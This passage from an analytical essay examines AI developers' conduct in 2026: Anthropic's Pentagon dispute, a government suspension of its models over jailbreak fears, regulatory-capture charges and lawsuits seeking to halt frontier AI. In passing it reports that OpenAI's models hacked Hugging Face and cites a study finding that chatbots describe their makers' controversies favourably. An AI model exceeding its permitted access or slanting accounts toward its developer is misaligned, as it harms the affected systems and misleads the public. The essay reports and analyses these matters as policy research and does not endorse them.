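Google's staff also have less influence over military work than they had during Project Maven. Fortune (2026) reports that the company answered objections to the new deal with a memo saying it "proudly" works with the armed forces. Google could also point out that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Some employees of Google and OpenAI, acting as individuals, supported Anthropic in court. OpenAI itself told the government it opposed the designation.

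### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the dispute over Claude's military uses, the government wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions, but in June 2026 it worried that the company's safeguards were too weak. On June 12, a day after Anthropic proposed an agency that could block dangerous models, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

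The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models (bypass their safeguards). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had given only verbal evidence of one narrow method, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It admitted that it could not prevent every jailbreak, but argued that requiring developers to do so would stop almost all new releases across the industry.

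Anthropic's account is the most detailed one available, but the company had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. The way the controls ended gives its account some support. Commerce let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again after about two weeks, and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities new frontier models to test before release. It also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Bove also cites a Politico report that Amodei had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

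Anthropic obeyed an order it thought was mistaken, which is consistent with its view that governments should be able to stop a release. It objected to the lack of a transparent legal process. The episode also shows a risk of giving governments the power to stop releases, since officials could use it against a company they were already fighting in court.

### Should governments or companies set the limits?

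Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, and said that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide the fate of the armed forces. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. Another objection to suppliers' restrictions is practical. Michael said that in a December meeting Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception. A commander facing an attack can't wait for a company's permission, and an armed force with many suppliers could end up working under many sets of rules. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank aligned with Trump, that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that such restrictions create.

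Amodei accepts that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he says Anthropic can decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe or undemocratic, and the Pentagon can then buy from someone else. He offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Lin likewise wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. According to Just Security, courts should have strong reasons to defer to the Pentagon if it decides that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive military work, but not if it is punishing a company for public advocacy.

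An elected government also includes Congress, which was far from passing limits on military AI when Google signed its contract. A contract term that allows every lawful use leaves many decisions to the Pentagon, because the Pentagon writes some of the policies that define what is allowed. Congress would be a more legitimate judge of surveillance than Hegseth or Amodei, since the question is how much privacy Americans should have. On autonomous weapons, a developer knows useful things about how its models fail, but the armed forces know more about the conditions in which they would use them.

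The Pentagon's freedom to buy elsewhere answers Hegseth's objection only while other suppliers exist. If every capable developer imposed the same restrictions, those restrictions would in effect be a law nobody had voted for. But Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from, so Anthropic's refusal did not prevent the Pentagon from doing anything the law allowed.

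## Do origins and structure explain conduct, or does commercial position?

Commercial position explains more of what AI developers do than their founders' beliefs or their legal structures do, but it does not explain why Anthropic risked so much business by refusing the Pentagon's terms. The main explanations often predict the same behaviour, so the most useful cases are those where their predictions differ.

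| Explanation | What it predicts | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' beliefs persist | A developer keeps its outlook when the market changes | Amodei wanted laboratories to cooperate in 2017 and again in 2026 | Musk feared AI but let xAI's benefit status lapse |
| Legal structure constrains | Companies with similar structures behave alike | OpenAI's nonprofit kept control after two states intervened | Anthropic and OpenAI split over the Massachusetts bill |
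| Commercial position decides | A developer changes its view when its products or rank change | Meta stopped publishing its best weights | Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms |
| Rivals and governments press developers into line | Developers become more alike, whoever founded them | Several frameworks let a developer relax its rules if rivals do | Meta refused the EU code that its competitors signed |

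### What founders believed

Researchers who study organisations call a founder's lasting influence "imprinting". The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations keep features of the period in which they began. James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton later followed nearly 200 Silicon Valley start-ups and found that founders' first ideas about managing people shaped the companies for years. Companies that changed that approach lost more staff. OpenAI's loss of safety researchers as it focused more on products fits that pattern.

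Dario Amodei's beliefs have been unusually stable. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, traces them to a 2013 debate about the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity, when Amodei did not yet work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped to make them cooperate. An adviser he hired that year proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Amodei's plan of September 2026 is much the same. By then he ran the leading company and could gain from a slowdown, but he had held these views since before he had a company to protect.

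But lasting beliefs do not guarantee consistent conduct. Amodei held these views both when Anthropic pledged to pause on its own and when it withdrew the pledge. Musk has feared AI for more than a decade, yet xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Altman has both recommended licensing and opposed approval before release. Founders' beliefs seem to influence which dangers a company talks about more than what it will give up to avoid them.

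It is also hard to separate beliefs from interests, because people who think AI is too dangerous to build rarely run AI companies. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper that favours restraint, argues that the industry selects leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI and expect large personal rewards from it. Some doubters leave, such as Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said the laboratories were "gambling with our lives".

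### What legal structure adds

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, and each has a separate body to protect its mission. Yet Anthropic backed the Massachusetts bill and refused the Pentagon's terms, while OpenAI opposed the bill and signed a Pentagon contract. Google, an ordinary company, also opposed the bill and signed a Pentagon contract.

Research on other companies suggests why legal form matters so little by itself. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita studied more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms, in US states that allow directors to consider the interests of employees and communities. The directors negotiated gains for shareholders, and often for executives, but obtained very little for anyone else. Public benefit corporations also depend on their directors' judgement.

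Foundations that control companies have a better record. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned Danish companies, such as the brewer Carlsberg, replace their managers less often and survive longer than comparable companies. This is encouraging for OpenAI's foundation, although OpenAI's mission is more likely than a brewery's to require it to stop selling a product. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) asks Tallarita what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts with profit. OpenAI's history suggests that an outsider who can enforce the commitment helps a great deal, since state attorneys general saved protections that OpenAI had planned to drop.

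Structure may also have effects that outsiders cannot see. Managers who expect a safety committee to reject a release may never propose it. But founders choose the structure, so a company with a strong trust may be cautious because its founders were, rather than because of the trust.

### Where commercial position decides

Meta offers the clearest test because its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has controlled it throughout and its legal structure has not changed. It published Llama's weights when it had little revenue to lose by doing so, then withheld the weights of Muse Spark after spending billions on a new AI division. Some staff, including Yann LeCun, had left by then, so commercial position may not be the whole explanation, but Zuckerberg decided the policy both times.

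Commercial interests can even change what a mission's central terms mean. OpenAI's Charter defined AGI by the work it could do. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft set a different test, $100 billion in profits. Microsoft's rights did not extend to AGI, so the definition affected how long it could use OpenAI's technology. Fletcher and Khan argue that a profit threshold can reward both companies for delay or ambiguity, even if the technology stays the same.

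Amodei followed his September plan with a more specific one on November 30, 2026, the day OpenAI proposed its own limits. Both of that day's proposals suited the companies that made them. Anthropic was widely seen as the leader, and OpenAI as a close competitor. Amodei suggested that every developer wait 60 to 90 days between models, which would keep the leader ahead. Under OpenAI's proposal, every developer would stop at the same level of ability, so those behind could catch up. This does not prove that either company chose its plan for commercial advantage, since OpenAI's limit also addresses a fear of building AI that nobody understands.

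Research on corporate political activity finds that companies lobby more as they grow and as government decisions affect them more. Anthropic and OpenAI fit this pattern well. According to the Financial Times analysis that 정 summarises, both want to prevent excessive regulation while gaining influence over the rules. The same report notes that Nvidia, whose chief executive is wary of a general slowdown, sells more chips when AI development and data-centre building speed up.

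Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the hardest case for the commercial explanation. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. At the earlier rate of roughly $9 billion a year, losing hundreds of millions or billions of dollars would have been serious. Anthropic also knew that the administration was hostile. Months before the dispute, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) described long-building frustration with the company.

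The beliefs of Anthropic's leaders explain the refusal better than marketing does. When they refused, they faced a specific threat of large losses and could only hope for goodwill. The refusal did bring in customers and may have pleased employees, but it is fairer to judge the leaders' motives by what they could expect at the time. If every expensive act counts as marketing, no evidence could count against the commercial explanation.

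### How rivals and governments make developers alike

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that each company can slow itself down but none can slow the others, so all may move faster than any thinks wise. They attribute this to how companies, capital and countries interact, and think it would happen even if everyone acted in good faith. Safety frameworks support this argument. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek have different founders, legal forms and governments, yet all four have adopted policies that can become looser when competitors have weaker safeguards or similar models.

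Governments have pushed developers both to add safeguards and to loosen them. The EU's code of practice probably led OpenAI to restore manipulation to its list of risks, while the Trump administration punished Anthropic for limiting military uses. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which compares companies' policy submissions, finds that Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for closer partnership with the government on security. The paper argues that presenting AI as a race against adversaries encourages acceleration more than regulation. The two companies have very different reputations but made a similar case, perhaps because they were addressing the same government.

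Lawsuits also put pressure on developers, though their effect is easy to overstate. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded that it had paused training of its most capable models. But Kahn had reported in August that OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. The security incident explains OpenAI's caution better than Florida's request does.

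### Why the evidence is weak

Only about ten developers can be compared, and they are not independent cases because they watch and imitate one another. The causes also overlap. Anthropic's founders feared AI, designed a trust to guard their mission and sold their models to businesses that value reliability. All three encourage caution, and no otherwise identical company lacks just one of them. One or two different decisions by a large developer could change the ranking of the explanations.

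The evidence is also uneven, because Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI's private emails and diaries public, while no comparable records from Anthropic's leaders are public. OpenAI's motives may look worse partly because outsiders know more about them. Most people who describe these companies' motives are founders, former employees, competitors, investors or campaigners, and so have something to gain from being believed.

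Chatbots can also be biased towards their own developers. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI describe their makers' controversies more favourably than other models do. It found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. The first four are young companies built around AI, while the other three are older and have large businesses outside AI. Seven companies are too few to show that this difference affects how models describe their makers, and the study does not establish whether any developer intended the bias.

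### The charge of regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. David Sacks applied the idea to Anthropic in October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him calling the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups. In this view, frightening warnings lead to strict rules, which would drive out smaller competitors and open models. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

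By August 2026 Sacks was attacking the idea of an AI agency as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. He predicted long queues of models awaiting approval and said China would not accept the same constraints. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted, but to stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he accused them of wanting an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". Sacks preferred to discipline developers through product liability, which lets people sue over harmful products, rather than through an approval process.

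Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, also uses the word "cartel", although he wants safety rules. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he recalls that American regulators officially recognised three credit-rating firms in 1975 without publishing criteria for other firms to qualify. The three earned fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later they were still the only recognised firms, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Gomez also cites European carmakers, which lobbied in 1985 for a waiver from competition law, arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers needed to control who sold and serviced them.

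The rating firms' history is a good argument against evaluators that depend on the companies they assess. Anthropic's plan partly addresses this dependence by suggesting public or shared funding and random assignment of evaluators. But the rating firms failed because they were too lenient, so their history also supports tougher evaluators. Gomez has his own interests too. Cohere competes with these companies, and its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed, so a demanding common standard could be a heavy burden for it.

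Critics across the political spectrum share some of these suspicions. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that large companies do not need to capture rules they wrote themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. From the left, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

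Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, mainly by exempting developers with low revenue or less capable models. Kahn adds that regulation doesn't have to destroy competition. San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, even though large chains probably find the rules easier to follow.

Alexander defends the developers' sincerity. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also points to people who gave up money to warn about AI, including Coxon, who probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks has suggested Coxon's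 resignation was "orchestrated", but that seems less likely given how much money Coxon probably lost.

Alexander shows that fear of AI is not a corporate invention, but a sincere person can still propose rules that help their company. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the bans removed their competition. A safety-minded AI company can have both motives. The technology investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei was surely sincere, but that his proposals would be good for Anthropic's business.

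It is therefore more useful to judge each rule by whom it burdens. Anthropic's exemptions for start-ups weaken Sacks's case, but its safety tests would probably burden open-weight developers, which supports it. Amodei has since said that people should be able to sue even a company that obeys the rules, so he is not asking for approval to replace liability. Liability alone is a poor protection against catastrophes, because it applies after the harm is done and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

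Capture can also mean keeping rules weak. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others. That concern applies at least as much to Meta's lobbying and the super PACs that oppose state safety laws as to Anthropic. Any attempt by Anthropic to capture the federal government has also gone badly so far, since the government blacklisted the company.

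Other critics say that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harm that AI already does. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues made this argument in 2023 in response to the open letter calling for a six-month pause. They wanted people to focus on worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power. California's SB 53 partly supports their argument, because it concerns only extreme harms and leading developers welcomed it.

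Evidence about public opinion goes against the claim that warnings about existential risk distract people from immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people and found that reading about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. Some state governments are also acting on both concerns at once. In October 2026, according to Claims Journal, eight states sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. In the same lawsuits, the states ask courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they follow human values.

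### The charge that safety makes the race respectable

Some people who want AI development stopped make the opposite complaint about Anthropic. They think that by warning of disaster and building the technology anyway, the company makes the whole race look responsible and attracts conscientious researchers who might otherwise have refused to take part. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing its safety methods. He has stayed even though he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

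If people like Hubinger left, less cautious people might replace them. Anthropic has had some good influence on its competitors, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within months of its first one. But Claude's success intensified the race, and Anthropic's later retreat from its pledge to pause gave other companies a respectable argument for not pausing alone.

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California court, asking it to stop the frontier AI race altogether. They sued under the state's law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege that recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence are unlawful. The OpenAI Foundation is also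 a defendant, although its purpose is to keep OpenAI to its mission.

The plaintiffs say that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems. They also claim to have diverted money and staff from other work to deal with the threat, which may help them show that they have a right to sue (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They cite past cyberattacks by AI models and the executives' own warnings, and object to the idea that dangerous development is inevitable, which Amodei has used to justify Anthropic's existence.

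The lawsuit partly addresses his argument that a company which stops alone achieves little, because an order would cover five major American developers together. The order would not cover Chinese developers such as Moonshot, whose best model was close to the American frontier in July. The plaintiffs must also persuade a judge to halt a major industry largely because of harm that has not yet happened, a decision that courts may prefer to leave to legislators. Because the lawsuit uses executives' warnings against them, other executives may decide to keep quiet.

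Public Citizen has also accused the industry of fighting regulation and then asking for help when its models became dangerous. That criticism is fair for Meta and partly fair for OpenAI, but less fair for Anthropic, which has supported most of the major safety bills since 2024.

### Why few people trust the developers

Distrust makes it harder for developers to get even the rules they sincerely want. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) argues that most people in the debate agree that AI needs oversight, but few trust the industry to shape it. Anthropic was warning that AI could destroy humanity while it prepared to raise money at an enormous valuation. Businesses that use cheap open models, many of them Chinese, feared losing access to them. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley suspected that a slowdown would preserve the leading companies' advantage.

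Amodei has called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust", and he does not think cheerful marketing can solve it. He told critics that their best argument against AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the large benefits they promised. Curing a major disease would improve the industry's reputation, but it would not show whether the next model was safe.

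Independent evaluators could provide that assurance, but the distrust extends to them too. Many safety organisations employ former OpenAI or Anthropic staff, accept free use of the companies' models or receive money from funders focused on existential risk. Olson reports that sceptics object to METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic, even though METR took no payment for its study of the company's research. Part of the difficulty is that many of the people who know enough to test frontier models learned how at the companies that build them.
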